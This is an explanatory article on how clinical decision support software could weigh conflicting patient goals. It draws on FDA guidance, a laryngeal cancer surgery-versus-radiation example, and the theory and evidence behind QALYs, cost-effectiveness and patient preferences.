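# Clinical decision support when patient goals conflict and cannot be fully written down

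## What does clinical decision support need to know about a patient's goals?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician or patient information or recommendations for a particular medical decision. Hospitals have used simple forms of it for decades, such as alerts that appear when a doctor prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic. Newer systems also recommend treatments, which usually differ in more than one way. The treatment with the best survival rate may also leave the patient disabled, cost the most, or leave later decisions to other people. Patients disagree about how much each of these matters, and nobody can say in advance how they would settle every conflict between them. Developers still have to give the software a rule for ranking outcomes, and that rule will be incomplete.

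The systems discussed here fall roughly into three kinds. A risk score turns a few facts about a patient into a probability, such as the chance of a heart attack given weight, smoking history and blood pressure. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each patient state, such as a particular dose for a given blood pressure and level of kidney function. Developers can write a policy by hand or have a computer learn one from past patients' records. A language model, the technology behind chatbots, takes free text and can estimate risks, recommend treatments or talk the choice through with the patient.

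Even a simple equation that recommends no treatment can depend on a judgment about goals. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the equation doctors use to estimate kidney function from a blood test, the patient's age and the patient's sex. Doctors use the estimate to set drug doses and to decide who qualifies for a kidney transplant. Until 2021, guidelines also recommended an adjustment for whether the patient was Black, because it brought the estimate closer to direct measurements. Major hospitals objected that the adjustment could delay transplants for Black patients and that it treated race as biology. A national task force eventually recommended a new equation without race to balance accuracy against equity, which meant deciding how much accuracy to give up.

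### The official definition

In the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some decision support software. The current rules of thumb are in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document that the agency released on January 29. FDA acknowledges there that people use the term "broadly and in different ways", and it settles a narrower matter, namely which software for health professionals escapes regulation as a device. Such software has to meet four conditions:

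- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers counts as a device.

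The third condition bears directly on patients' goals. FDA accepts software that offers a list of options, even a ranked list, but not software that issues "a specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". In the 2022 version, FDA firmly opposed giving a single selected answer instead of a list, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026). Under the more lenient 2026 version, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

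Whether only one option is appropriate can depend on what the patient wants. In one of FDA's examples, software uses the history, symptom duration and clinical findings of a patient with chronic low back pain to recommend a single pathway, either conservative management or referral to a spine surgeon. Two people with identical findings could reasonably want different pathways, since one may accept the risks of an operation for a chance of being rid of the pain and the other may not. In another example, software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment takes patient preferences as an input, but the example does not specify how the software should use them.

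The fourth condition relies on the professional to catch bad advice. FDA recommends that developers describe the intended use, the inputs, the data and validation behind the algorithm, and anything missing or unexpected in the patient's own data. None of these items explicitly covers how the software weighs one outcome against another, although a developer could report it as part of the method. Professional review is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, in *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, cite a study of primary care physicians who checked AI-written messages to patients. More than half failed to find and fix all the errors, and between 35% and 45% sent erroneous messages unedited. A recommendation based on the wrong priorities for the patient would probably be even harder to catch, because it need not contain any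 factual error.

Dullabh and colleagues use a broader concept, "patient-centered" decision support. It covers software that uses data from patients, including their preferences, and software that helps with shared decision-making, in which patients and clinicians discuss the evidence and the patient's values until they reach a decision acceptable to both. On this view, the software needs the patient's goals as an input, along with laboratory results.

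### Diagnosis and treatment choice

AI is now very good at diagnosis, which is one part of clinical reasoning. In October 2026 Microsoft published results in *Science* for its MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, alongside an announcement, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system has a language model play a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. It found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians found it in 36% of cases with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

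An earlier version of *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test Microsoft's researchers used to arrive at such scores. The system or physician starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask for everything else. A second language model, which holds the full case file, releases a finding only in response to a specific question or test order. When the system commits to a diagnosis, a third model compares it with the published one and marks it from 1 to 5. A mark of 4 or more counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's management would then remain largely unchanged. Physicians who graded a sample of the same answers mostly agreed with the automated judge. Agreement was 0.70 for the system's diagnoses and 0.87 for those of human doctors, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. *SDBench*,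 the released version of the test, keeps the same marking scale.

All of this requires a correct answer to compare with. Two experts who know a case can agree on which infection a patient has without asking about her priorities. Some treatment choices are like this too. Yu and colleagues describe an eight-year-old boy who is very short for his age, has almost no growth hormone and carries a mutation in the gene that encodes it. Giving him the hormone is uncontroversial. They also describe a 14-year-old boy who is at the 10th percentile for height, has no known mutation affecting growth and has a hormone level near the borderline. Treating him is controversial, partly because experts disagree about where the borderline lies and partly because the people involved may weigh the benefits and harms differently. The boy may think that even a possible two centimetres are worth years of daily injections.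 His doctor may weigh the rare adverse effects against a gain that is likely to be minimal or nil, and his insurer may take a third view. When Yu and colleagues instructed GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to take the part of the doctor, the insurer and the parents in turn, they could steer its response to the same case towards each party's view. A judge would have no published answer against which to mark those responses.

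Goals also affect diagnosis, because somebody has to decide how much testing is enough. Nori and colleagues therefore scored the cost of the tests as well as the accuracy of the diagnosis. In the 2025 version of the work, one configuration of their system was right in 79.9% of cases at an average of $2,397 per case, and another was right in 85.5% at $7,184. That is about $85,000 of extra testing for each additional correct diagnosis. Deciding which configuration is better requires some view on what a correct diagnosis is worth. The simulations measured nothing after the diagnosis and, as EconoTimes notes, did not establish treatment quality or patient outcomes.

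### Surgery or radiation for cancer of the larynx

McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) studied a simple case of conflicting goals in treatment choice, a cancer of the larynx that had immobilised the vocal cords but had not spread to adjacent structures. If surgeons removed the larynx, about 60% of patients were alive three years later, but without normal speech. Radiation preserved normal or nearly normal speech, but only 30 to 40% of patients survived for three years. The researchers interviewed 37 healthy volunteers (12 firefighters and 25 managers and executives) about how they valued length of life and the ability to speak. They used the answers to work out which treatment suited each person's attitudes, and concluded that about 20% of the volunteers, or roughly seven people, would choose radiation.

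Doctors now often combine radiation with chemotherapy to save the larynx, so the figures are an illustration and not a guide to care. The volunteers were also imagining an illness they did not have, and patients may judge it differently. The example is useful because it involves few medical facts, and a volunteer who prefers radiation can accept every survival figure and still disagree with one who prefers surgery.

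Software that recommends one of the two treatments would need an objective, a rule or score for ranking the possible outcomes. (In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, this is usually called a reward.) If the objective were the number of patients alive after three years, the software would recommend surgery to everybody, since 60 out of 100 patients survive that long with surgery and 30 to 40 with radiation. If it counted only patients who are alive and can speak normally, surgery would score close to zero and the software would recommend radiation to everybody. Both objectives are easy to compute, but neither matches what most people want, which is to live and to speak.

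An objective that includes both survival and speech needs a weight, which is how much one goal counts against the other. The developer might count a survivor who has lost normal speech as some fraction of a survivor who has kept it. The system will recommend surgery if that fraction is close to one and radiation if it is close to zero, and a short calculation finds the point where the recommendation changes. An objective that counts only survivors sets the fraction to exactly one, so a developer who leaves speech out has treated it as worth nothing, probably without noticing.

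The choice is therefore a preference-sensitive decision, meaning that both options are medically reasonable and the best one depends on what the patient values. Software that recommended surgery to all 37 volunteers would have suited about four in five of them. Even a careful check of its survival predictions against hospital records would not have shown that the recommendation did not suit the rest.

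Even the survival figure is a proxy. Patients want more years of life, and researchers use survival three years after treatment as a measurable substitute. Two treatments with the same survival at three years could differ a good deal at ten. "Normal speech" is also a proxy for whatever a person does with their voice, which for one patient is mostly work and for another mostly conversation at home. Proxies are unavoidable, but they can fail in particular cases. Nori and colleagues, for instance, use a test's price to represent its invasiveness and delay as well as its monetary cost. That works as long as expensive tests tend to be the unpleasant ones. For a patient who dreads needles but does not mind scanners, ranking tests by price may put them in the wrong order.

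### Four principles without a ranking

Medical ethics has a standard list of four principles: autonomy (respect the patient's own decisions), beneficence (act for the patient's good), nonmaleficence (avoid causing harm) and justice (distribute benefits and burdens fairly). The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set them out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, and medical schools have taught them widely since.

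All four principles apply to the cancer patient, and they conflict. Beneficence seems to favour surgery if the patient's good means a longer life, but it is less clear what it favours if a good life for this patient requires a voice. Non-maleficence weighs against both removing the larynx and lowering the chance of survival. Autonomy supports whichever treatment the patient chooses after hearing the facts. Justice requires considering other people, such as those who might have used the same operating theatre or money.

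Beauchamp and Childress gave the principles no fixed order. Each principle is binding unless it conflicts with another, in which case the people involved have to judge which matters more in that situation. A doctor can follow this advice with a patient in the room, but it is less useful to a developer, who has to give the software a definite rule before the patient arrives. The principles provide only a list of goals, without weights.

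### Three gaps

An objective is partly specified when some of its goals, weights or circumstances are missing, or when the developer knows them only within a range. These gaps have different causes, and filling one does not help fill the others.

The simplest gap is a missing goal. An objective that counts only survivors leaves out speech. One that covers survival and speech still leaves out the permanent opening in the neck through which a patient breathes after the operation, which some patients may mind more than losing their voice. More data will not reveal the omission if nobody recorded what matters to the patient.

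In other cases, the objective includes the goal, but its weight is unknown. For example, the developer knows that patients care about speech but not how much this patient does. The clinician can at least ask the patient, and a rough answer may be enough if every plausible weight leads to the same treatment.

Both of these gaps have a counterpart in decision analysis, which involves listing the options and their possible outcomes, giving each outcome a probability and a value, and choosing the option that does best overall. Yu and colleagues point out that the validity of such an analysis depends on how completely the analyst specifies the outcomes and how well they measure the values and estimate the probabilities. The probabilities are a question of medical fact. Following more patients would narrow the 30 to 40% range for survival after radiation, but it would not establish how much the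 next patient values speech.

The remaining gap appears when circumstances arise that nobody had in mind when the patient stated the weights. A teacher might choose radiation so that she can keep working. Two years later she has retired, the cancer has come back, and the surgeons offer to operate. She was honest about how much her voice mattered, but she was thinking of a classroom. New treatments can have the same effect. A patient in 1981 could have stated exactly how to trade survival against speech, but that would not have helped with a drug that saves the larynx and damages hearing, because nobody was asking about hearing at the time.

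## How can length and quality of life be combined in one objective?

Software that weighs survival against speech needs a number for how good life is without normal speech, which health economists call a health utility. Full health has a utility of 1, death has a utility of 0, and a state that somebody considers worse than death has a negative utility. Multiplying the utility of a state by the years a patient spends in it gives quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), the most widely used way of combining length and quality of life in one objective. Most tests suggest that ranking treatments by QALYs only roughly matches how a particular patient would rank them.

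### Two ways to measure a health utility

In a standard gamble, an interviewer asks a person to choose between two options. One is to live a fixed number of years, say ten, in the health state being valued. The other is a treatment that gives ten years in full health if it works and kills the person immediately if it fails. The interviewer varies the chance of success, p, until the person finds the two options equally good. That value of p is the utility of the health state.

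Suppose a woman considers ten years without normal speech. She would accept a treatment with a 95% chance of success and refuse one with a 70% chance, and at 85% she cannot choose. Her utility for life without normal speech is then 0.85, because the gamble is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0. This step relies on the assumption in expected utility theory that people value a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

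A time trade-off measures the utility of a health state without using a gamble. The interviewer offers a choice between t years in that state and a shorter time, x years, in full health, and varies x until the person is indifferent. The utility is x/t. If a woman regards ten years without normal speech as equal to eight years in full health, her utility for that state by this method is 8/10, or 0.8.

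The method must be changed for someone who would rather die immediately than live ten years in the state, because she has no healthy years to give up. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* describes the usual remedy, in which the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones. If she would trade all 20 years for seven healthy ones, she considers the ten bad years equivalent to losing three healthy years, so the utility of the state is −0.3.

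### From utilities to QALYs

In *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026) calculate QALYs by multiplying the time in each health state by the utility of that state and adding the results. A patient who spends two years at a utility of 0.9, five years at 0.6 and a last year at 0.3 has 1.8 + 3.0 + 0.3 = 5.1 QALYs from eight years of life. If the outcome is uncertain, the analyst multiplies the QALYs for each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds the results. Software can then rank treatments by their expected QALYs.

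Adjusting length of life for its quality can greatly change a comparison between groups. Turner and colleagues cite figures for England, where life expectancy at birth was 79.67 years for men and 83.33 years for women. After researchers adjusted each year for the average health of people of that age and sex, both figures were about 68.2 years, so almost all of women's 3.66-year advantage disappeared.

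### The cancer example in numbers

McNeil and colleagues give three-year survival as 60% for surgery and 30 to 40% for radiation, which we can take as 35%. If everyone who survives radiation is in full health, and life without normal speech has utility u, surgery scores 0.60 × u and radiation scores 0.35 × 1. Radiation scores higher when u is below 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58.

In the standard gamble, a person at the threshold utility of 0.58 would accept at most a 42% risk of immediate death to get her voice back. By this calculation, anyone who would refuse a risk that large should have surgery. The threshold is 0.50 if radiation saves 30% of patients and 0.67 if it saves 40%, so better survival data could change the recommendation for a patient whose utility is 0.6, but not for one at 0.9.

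The calculation treats a death in the first week the same as one just before the end of the three years. If patients who die within three years live for 18 months on average under either treatment, surgery gives 2.4 × u QALYs over the three years and radiation gives 2.025, so the threshold rises to 0.84. The treatments now differ less in the amount of life they provide, so a smaller loss in quality of life from being unable to speak is enough to justify radiation.

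Counting survival beyond three years lowers the threshold again. If everyone alive at three years lives for ten more, surgery gives 8.4 × u QALYs and radiation 5.525, so the threshold is 0.66. These life spans are invented, but they show how much the threshold can depend on how many years the developer counts. A patient with a utility of 0.75 should have surgery under two of the three calculations and radiation under the other.

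Complications matter too. If difficulty swallowing reduces life after radiation to a utility of 0.9, the original threshold falls from 0.58 to 0.525.

Radiation combined with chemotherapy now gives cure rates similar to surgery, according to Fung, Lyden and colleagues in *Voice and swallowing outcomes of an organ-preservation trial for advanced laryngeal cancer*. When cure rates are similar, the choice depends on quality of life after treatment, and speech may not account for the difference. They note that in an earlier national trial, patients who successfully kept the larynx had a better overall quality of life than long-term survivors of its removal, but did not rate their speech as better.

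Hamilton, Bins and colleagues (2015), in *Quality compared to quantity of life in laryngeal cancer*, used the time trade-off to value the modern options. They gave 114 participants written descriptions of life after each treatment, with a good or a poor result. The average utilities were:

| | Good result | Poor result |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy with radiation | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Removal of the larynx | 0.56 | 0.33 |

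These participants cared far more about how well the treatment turned out than about which treatment it was. An objective that assigned one utility to having a larynx and another to having none would miss most of what mattered to them, and it would poorly represent the 38% who preferred to have the larynx removed.

### The conditions behind the formula

Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein (1980), in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status*, investigated what conditions a person's preferences must meet for a formula of this kind to represent them. They were interested in individual treatment decisions for heart and kidney disease, and applied their results to deciding whether to prescribe coronary bypass surgery. Their analysis assumes that the person follows expected utility theory. For the ordinary QALY formula to hold, the person's preferences must also satisfy utility independence,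 constant proportional trade-off and risk neutrality over life years.

Utility independence means that a person's attitude to gambles about health does not depend on how long they will live, and their attitude to gambles about length of life does not depend on their health. A standard gamble should therefore give a health state the same utility whether it lasts two years or 20. The preferences of a violinist with a hand tremor could easily violate this condition. With two years to live, she might accept up to a 1% risk of death to cure the tremor, which gives living with it a utility of 0.99. With 20 years of concerts ahead of her, she might accept up to 15%, which gives a utility of 0.85.

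Under constant proportional trade-off, people would give up the same share of their remaining life for a given improvement in health, however much life remains. Someone who would give up two years out of ten to be free of pain would also give up one year out of five, or about ten weeks out of one year. But a man with one year left, whose first grandchild is due in eleven months, may refuse to give up any of it.

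Risk neutrality over life years means that, with health held fixed, only the average number of years matters. In Turner and colleagues' example, a risk-neutral person is indifferent between one extra year for certain and an even chance of no extra years or two. People who care about the spread of outcomes are not risk neutral. Suppose a drug gives a patient eight years in full health for certain, and an operation gives her an even chance of 20 years in full health or immediate death. The operation has the higher expected QALYs, ten compared with eight, but a mother of small children may still prefer the drug even if she understands the probabilities.

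If utility independence and constant proportional trade-off hold but risk neutrality fails, analysts can adjust the formula for risk by multiplying the years by the time trade-off utility and raising the product to a power r. An r below 1 represents risk aversion. The standard gamble utility then equals the time trade-off utility raised to the power r, so the two methods give different numbers.

This can change a recommendation. With r at 0.7, a patient whose time trade-off utility is 0.50 has a standard gamble utility of about 0.62. In the cancer example, these numbers fall on opposite sides of 0.58, so she could answer honestly in both interviews and get a recommendation for radiation after one and surgery after the other. The gamble is the better guide there, because the calculation compares chances of being alive. A developer who takes utilities from published studies therefore has to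 check which method produced them.

### Why risk neutrality matters most

Bleichrodt, Wakker and Johannesson (1997), in *Characterizing QALYs by Risk Neutrality*, showed that a shorter list of conditions is enough. Their proof is simple. Choose one health state and plot the utility of living in it against the number of years. If the person is risk neutral, the plot is a straight line, since otherwise a gamble would be worth more or less than its average number of years. Do the same for every other state. The lines may have different slopes, but all of them must start from the same point, because it makes no difference which state a person spends zero years in. Set that starting point to 0. Each line then gives utility as the number of years times a constant for the state:

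U(Q, T) = V(Q) × T

The QALY formula is U(Q, T) = V(Q) × T, where Q is the health state, T is the number of years and V(Q) is the utility of the state. Utility independence and constant proportional trade-off follow from this formula, because the ratio between the values of U for any two health states is the same at every length of life.

Bleichrodt and colleagues concluded that a critic of QALYs who accepts risk neutrality cannot consistently reject the other two conditions, and that evidence against either of those conditions is also evidence against risk neutrality. Since studies generally find that people are not risk neutral about length of life, Bleichrodt and colleagues considered QALYs at best an approximation, usable where departures from risk neutrality are not too extreme.

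All of this applies to a state of health that stays the same until death, but in most illnesses health changes over time. Adding up QALYs across different states requires a further assumption, that the value of each period does not depend on what comes before or after it. Nine good years and one year of severe illness then get the same total whether the severe year comes first or last, though a patient may well care about the order.

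### Do people's answers fit the conditions?

In *The Validity of QALYs* (1997), Bleichrodt and Johannesson tested utility independence and constant proportional trade-off on 172 students in Stockholm and Rotterdam. The students read descriptions of back pain and rheumatism. In the milder state, a person could manage all tasks at home and at work with some difficulty, often had light to moderate pain and could not take part in certain leisure activities. About half of the students valued this state by both methods, first over 10 years and then over 30.

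The average time trade-off utility was nearly the same over ten years (0.79) as over 30 (0.78), as constant proportional trade-off requires. The average standard gamble utility fell from 0.90 to 0.85, although utility independence requires it to stay the same. These students would accept about a 10% risk of immediate death to avoid ten years of the condition, and about 15% to avoid 30 years of it. Their standard gamble utilities were also well above their time trade-off utilities, as one would expect from people who dislike taking risks with their lives.

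Individual answers varied a lot around the averages. Only ten students gave answers that fitted both conditions exactly. That is a harsh test for people who had probably never considered such questions, so Bleichrodt and Johannesson also allowed for vague preferences. Students could mark a range of answers between which they found it hard to choose, and the researchers counted overlapping ranges as agreement. Many students gave only a single number, so in a further analysis the researchers assigned them a typical range.

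| Share of students who satisfied | Exact answers | With the ranges students marked | With assigned ranges as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant proportional trade-off | 22.7% | 37.0% | 90.1% |
| Utility independence | 13.4% | 18.0% | 75.6% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10.5% | 68.6% |

Bleichrodt and Johannesson treat the middle column as a minimum and the last column as a maximum. The risk-adjusted formula therefore fit between about a tenth and two-thirds of the students, depending on how vague one thinks their preferences were. The ordinary formula would presumably fit fewer students, since it also assumes risk neutrality, which the experiment did not test.

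The length of time in the question also affects other people's answers. In *The time horizon matters*, Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015) asked members of the UK public to value osteoarthritis over ten years and over their own remaining life expectancy. Utilities tended to be lower when people considered their remaining life expectancy. According to the review *Time trade-off: one methodology, different methods*, time trade-off values often fall as the period lengthens, but the evidence is mixed and in some studies they rise. A developer therefore could not correct for this effect by applying the same adjustment to everybody.

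In *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, Craig, Rand and colleagues examined how value depends on length of life in a much larger sample of 5,367 people. In an online survey, each person made 30 to 40 choices between a longer life with health problems and a shorter life without them. Under the QALY formula, value is proportional to life span, so ten years in a state are worth ten times as much as one. The formula fitted the answers much better when the researchers raised life span to a power of about 0.415, which makes ten years worth only 2.6 times as much as one.

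"Proportionality" in this result differs from constant proportional trade-off. If somebody regards eight healthy years as equal to ten years in a poor state, raising every life span to the same power still leaves four healthy years equal to five in the poor state, so the share of life the person gives up is unchanged. The survey is evidence against the straight line in Bleichrodt and colleagues' proof, and it is useful because the respondents faced no gambles.

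The size of the effect is less certain, because the best-fitting power was 0.403 when the survey gave life spans in days and 0.654 when it gave them in years. At 0.654, ten years are worth about 4.5 times as much as one. How much people value their lives should not depend on the unit, so some of the curve probably comes from how people read numbers.

### Maximal endurable time

A curved line still runs in one direction, so more time in a state is always better or always worse. But some people would rather live in a very poor state for a while than die immediately, and past a certain point more time in it becomes worse for them. Researchers call this point the maximal endurable time.

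For *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Australian adults in 2021 as they chose between descriptions of lives that differed in health and length. Almost half valued extra time in very poor health only up to a point, which ranged from three months to two years. They talked of being able to "soldier on" for a short time.

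No single utility can reproduce the preferences of a patient who would accept six months on a ventilator rather than die, but would choose death over five years on it. With a utility of 0.1, six months are worth 0.05 QALYs and five years are worth 0.5, so the formula ranks the five years highest. With a utility of −0.1, both are worse than death. Software that used either number would get one of the two choices wrong, and the error could be serious if the question were whether to continue treatment.

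The interviews revealed other difficulties. Most participants thought the last few weeks of life had special value because they would use them to say goodbye, put their affairs in order or pass on computer passwords. To them, living three more weeks rather than dying now was worth much more than three weeks' worth of QALYs. By contrast, some regarded 15 and 18 years as practically the same.

Some participants also ignored a health problem if it was equally severe in both of the lives they were comparing, even when one life was longer. One "just put a line through it". This conflicts with the QALY formula, in which ten years of pain reduce the total twice as much as five. These participants seem to have added separate judgments of health and length of life instead of multiplying them, as the formula does.

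Peasgood and colleagues chose the 21 participants for variety, so "almost half" is not an estimate for Australians in general. The questions were also hypothetical, and even thoughtful people could contradict themselves. One participant, thinking about family, preferred three years in the worst possible health to immediate death. The same participant later preferred immediate death to six months in a somewhat better state, having begun to see a heart attack as a clean end. But researchers had already found maximal endurable time with both the standard gamble and the time trade-off, so the pattern is not limited to these interviews.

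### Is aversion to risk a preference or a distortion?

Most tests of QALYs that use gambles assume expected utility theory, but people are known to depart from it. They tend to overweight small probabilities and to mind losses more than they enjoy equal gains. Doctor, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2004) suspected that these tendencies explained much of the evidence against QALYs, so in *A new and more robust test of QALYs* they designed a test that allows for both.

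Their participants were patients who had suffered a head injury six months earlier. Each considered four gambles on length of life, such as a choice between 14 years for certain and a treatment that would give either 20 years or four. In every gamble, the certain option lay five-eighths of the way from the worse outcome to the better one. If a patient values each extra year of life equally, they should demand the same chance of success in all four gambles, however they weigh probabilities.

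For 27 of the 34 patients in the analysis (29 by a second statistical method), the answers did not differ significantly between the gambles. But the patients were far from risk neutral. On average they demanded an 80 to 84% chance of success, while someone who cared only about the average number of years would have accepted 62.5%. One patient wanted 85% before giving up the certain 14 years. Under expected utility theory, this answer implies that the value of life years is strongly curved, with the value of 14 years lying 85% of the way from that of four years to that of 20. After Doctor and colleagues corrected for typical distortions of probability and for loss aversion, the figure was 57%, close to the 62.5% of a straight line.

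The test was not very sensitive. If the patients' true values had followed a moderate curve, with a power of two-thirds, it would have had a good chance of detecting the curve in only about a third of them. Doctor and colleagues point out that a more sensitive analysis of the whole group also found no systematic departure from a straight line. The study is reasonable evidence that life years themselves may have roughly constant value for many people, and that their caution comes from how they treat risk.

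Doctor et al. recommend correcting utilities for the distortions, since a biased utility leads to a bad recommendation. That seems right for a patient who refuses an operation because a 1% chance of death feels like 10%, but wrong for the mother who wants to be sure of the next eight years. Both would demand a high chance of success in a standard gamble, so a system that advises patients cannot tell from that answer alone whether it reflects a distorted sense of the risk or a wish for certainty.

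### Populations and single patients

Many health economists know about these failures and still defend QALYs, mostly because they want them for a different purpose. Weinstein, Torrance and McGuire (2009), in *QALYs*, describe the measure as an aid for people dividing scarce resources among health programmes. Such people need a common unit to compare, for example, a hepatitis treatment with a measles vaccination programme. Counting cases of liver failure and measles does not provide one, and counting deaths ignores what health care does for people who survive. Turner and colleagues argue that a consistent and explicit measure also leaves less room for interest groups and political whims.

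In *Public deliberation on health gain measures*, stakeholders and community members compared several measures of health gain and favoured the QALY because it quantifies length and quality of life in a simple way. The Schaeffer Center (2025), a health policy centre at the University of Southern California, objects that the public and health care decision-makers often reject QALYs, and that the measure systematically misses important parts of individual preferences.

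A defender of QALYs can accept much of this objection, because an official can use them without claiming that they represent anybody's preferences. Turner and colleagues explain that economic evaluations usually treat health as the goal, and on that view the conditions set out by Pliskin and colleagues matter much less. Risk neutrality is also more reasonable for large numbers of people. If a programme gives each of 10,000 patients an independent, even chance of gaining either no extra years or two extra years, the total will be very close to 10,000 years, so the official takes very little risk.

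Each patient still faces risk, and Thoma argues in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Risky Health Interventions* (2024) that evaluations for whole populations should account for that risk. Thoma suggests that analysts either measure attitudes to risk separately and include them, or give politicians and the public more information about the risks that individuals face. Some economists have already modified the QALY to reflect attitudes to risk. Turner and colleagues describe a framework called Generalized Risk-Adjusted Cost-Effectiveness (GRACE), which allows for risk aversion and includes the conventional QALY as a special case.

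The defence is much weaker for a single patient with cancer of the larynx. She will have the treatment once, so good and bad outcomes do not average out. She also has no reason to maximise a standard measure of health if doing so conflicts with what she wants from the rest of her life.

Another problem is that most evaluations take their utilities from surveys of the general public. Schneider (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, notes that for one common questionnaire, researchers need about 1,000 participants to estimate even a basic set of values. Data from these surveys generally cannot reveal the preferences of any given individual. It is also not obvious which average should represent a population. Devlin (2017) points out that the mean gives the average of people's values, while the median gives the value of the average person, and that choosing between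 them can change conclusions about what society prefers.

Even a perfectly measured average utility can lead to the wrong treatment for an individual patient. Suppose that eight out of ten people with the cancer put the utility of life without normal speech at 0.8, and the other two put it at 0.3. The mean is 0.7, which is above the threshold of 0.58. Surgery for all ten scores 4.2 in total and radiation for all ten scores 3.5, so an official who can fund only one treatment should choose surgery. Giving each person the treatment that suits them scores 4.54. For each of the two who put the utility at 0.3, surgery scores 0.18 and radiation 0.35, so a doctor treating one of them gains nothing by using the mean.

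Putting the patient's own utility into the formula accounts for how she differs from the average patient, which may be enough in the cancer example. It does not help a patient who has a maximal endurable time or dislikes gambling with her life, because the formula still multiplies years by a constant.

It also does not add anything that the formula leaves out. Weinstein, one of the three researchers who derived the conditions in 1980, reviewed ten common arguments against cost-effectiveness analysis in a lecture, *Cost-per-QALY in the US and Britain* (2011). He rejected most of them, but thought the one with perhaps the most merit was that QALYs do not reflect everything people care about in health care. His example was a genetic test for a risk that nobody can do anything about. A patient might want to know the result even though it would not lengthen her life or improve her health.

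## Can cost and autonomy be placed on the same scale?

An objective built from QALYs ignores what a treatment costs and who gets to decide on it. Economists usually add cost by putting a price on a QALY. This works reasonably well for a health service dividing a budget, but less well for a single patient. Autonomy is harder to add because the word covers several things. One of them, the right to refuse treatment, probably does not belong in a sum.

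### Net monetary benefit

The usual formula compares a treatment with an alternative:

net monetary benefit = (λ × QALYs gained) − added cost

Here λ is the money value of one QALY, and the treatment is worth buying if the result is positive. Suppose a new drug gives 0.5 more QALYs than the old one and costs $40,000 more. If λ is $50,000, a commonly cited figure, the net monetary benefit is $25,000 − $40,000, or −$15,000, and the payer should keep using the old drug. If λ is $100,000, the result is +$10,000. The recommendation changes when λ passes $80,000, so λ is a weight, like the value of speech in the cancer example.

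With a fixed budget, λ has a fairly clear meaning because it represents the health that other patients would lose. If a health service's other spending produces one QALY for every $50,000, $40,000 would produce 0.8 QALYs elsewhere, more than the 0.5 from the new drug.

Doctors may not use the same figure as economists. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* (Krammer and Heinzerling, 2014) cites a survey in which 88% of Massachusetts oncologists thought cost should not influence their treatment decisions. Most nevertheless thought two to four extra months of life justified spending $70,000, which implies a λ of about $300,000.

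### Whose cost counts?

A patient deciding whether to take the new drug makes a different calculation. Suppose her insurer pays $38,000 of the extra cost and she pays $2,000. With λ at $50,000, the net monetary benefit is −$13,000 for the insurer and +$23,000 for her. If she turns the drug down, she cannot spend the insurer's $38,000 on something else.

Her own λ need not be $50,000 either. It depends on what she would otherwise do with the money, and it may not be constant. A health service can treat a $40,000 bill as 20 times as bad as a $2,000 bill, but a family might manage the smaller bill and lose their home over the larger one.

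Patients bear some costs that payers do not. Longo (2022), in *Societal Perspectives and Real-World Cost-Effectiveness*, notes that analyses done for payers tend to leave out patients' own bills, their travel costs, and income lost by them and their caregivers. Six weeks of daily radiotherapy may be cheap for an insurer but ruinous for a self-employed driver who lives three hours from the hospital. Conversely, a treatment that is expensive for the payer may cause the patient no financial hardship (*Impact of outpatient radiotherapy on direct non-medical cost*).

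Research on patients' preferences covers only some of these costs. *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies. Eight asked about cost, but only about out-of-pocket treatment expenses, not lost income. Patients also care about the burden on their family. *Age and sex-based differences in therapy preferences among patients with cancer* (Dhakal, Wichman and colleagues, 2026) asked 300 patients in Nebraska how important it was to spare family and friends a significant burden. The typical rating was 8 or 9 out of 10, about the same as for affordable treatment. The patients disagreed widely about what was affordable. More than $5,000 out of pocket was unacceptable to 34% of them, while 25% would pay $20,000 or more for an effective treatment.

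The same person may also weigh a payer's money differently from their own. Krammer and Heinzerling asked 30 melanoma patients about ipilimumab, then a new and very expensive drug that extended life by about two months on average. Offered a choice between the drug and €100,000 in cash, 68% chose the drug. But when they had to spend €1.2 million from a health fund, 79% preferred palliative care for 245 people to ipilimumab for ten. These answers are consistent, because the second question showed what other patients would lose. The first result is less certain, however, because 41% agreed and only 24% disagreed when asked whether they would rather spend money at their disposal on something other than the drug.

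Doctors may misjudge how much cost matters to their patients. *Is There Any Difference in Preferences Between Patients and Physicians?* (Xiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied medication choices for type 2 diabetes in China. Patients would pay 277 yuan a month for a drug that also protected the heart, while physicians thought 864 yuan was reasonable.

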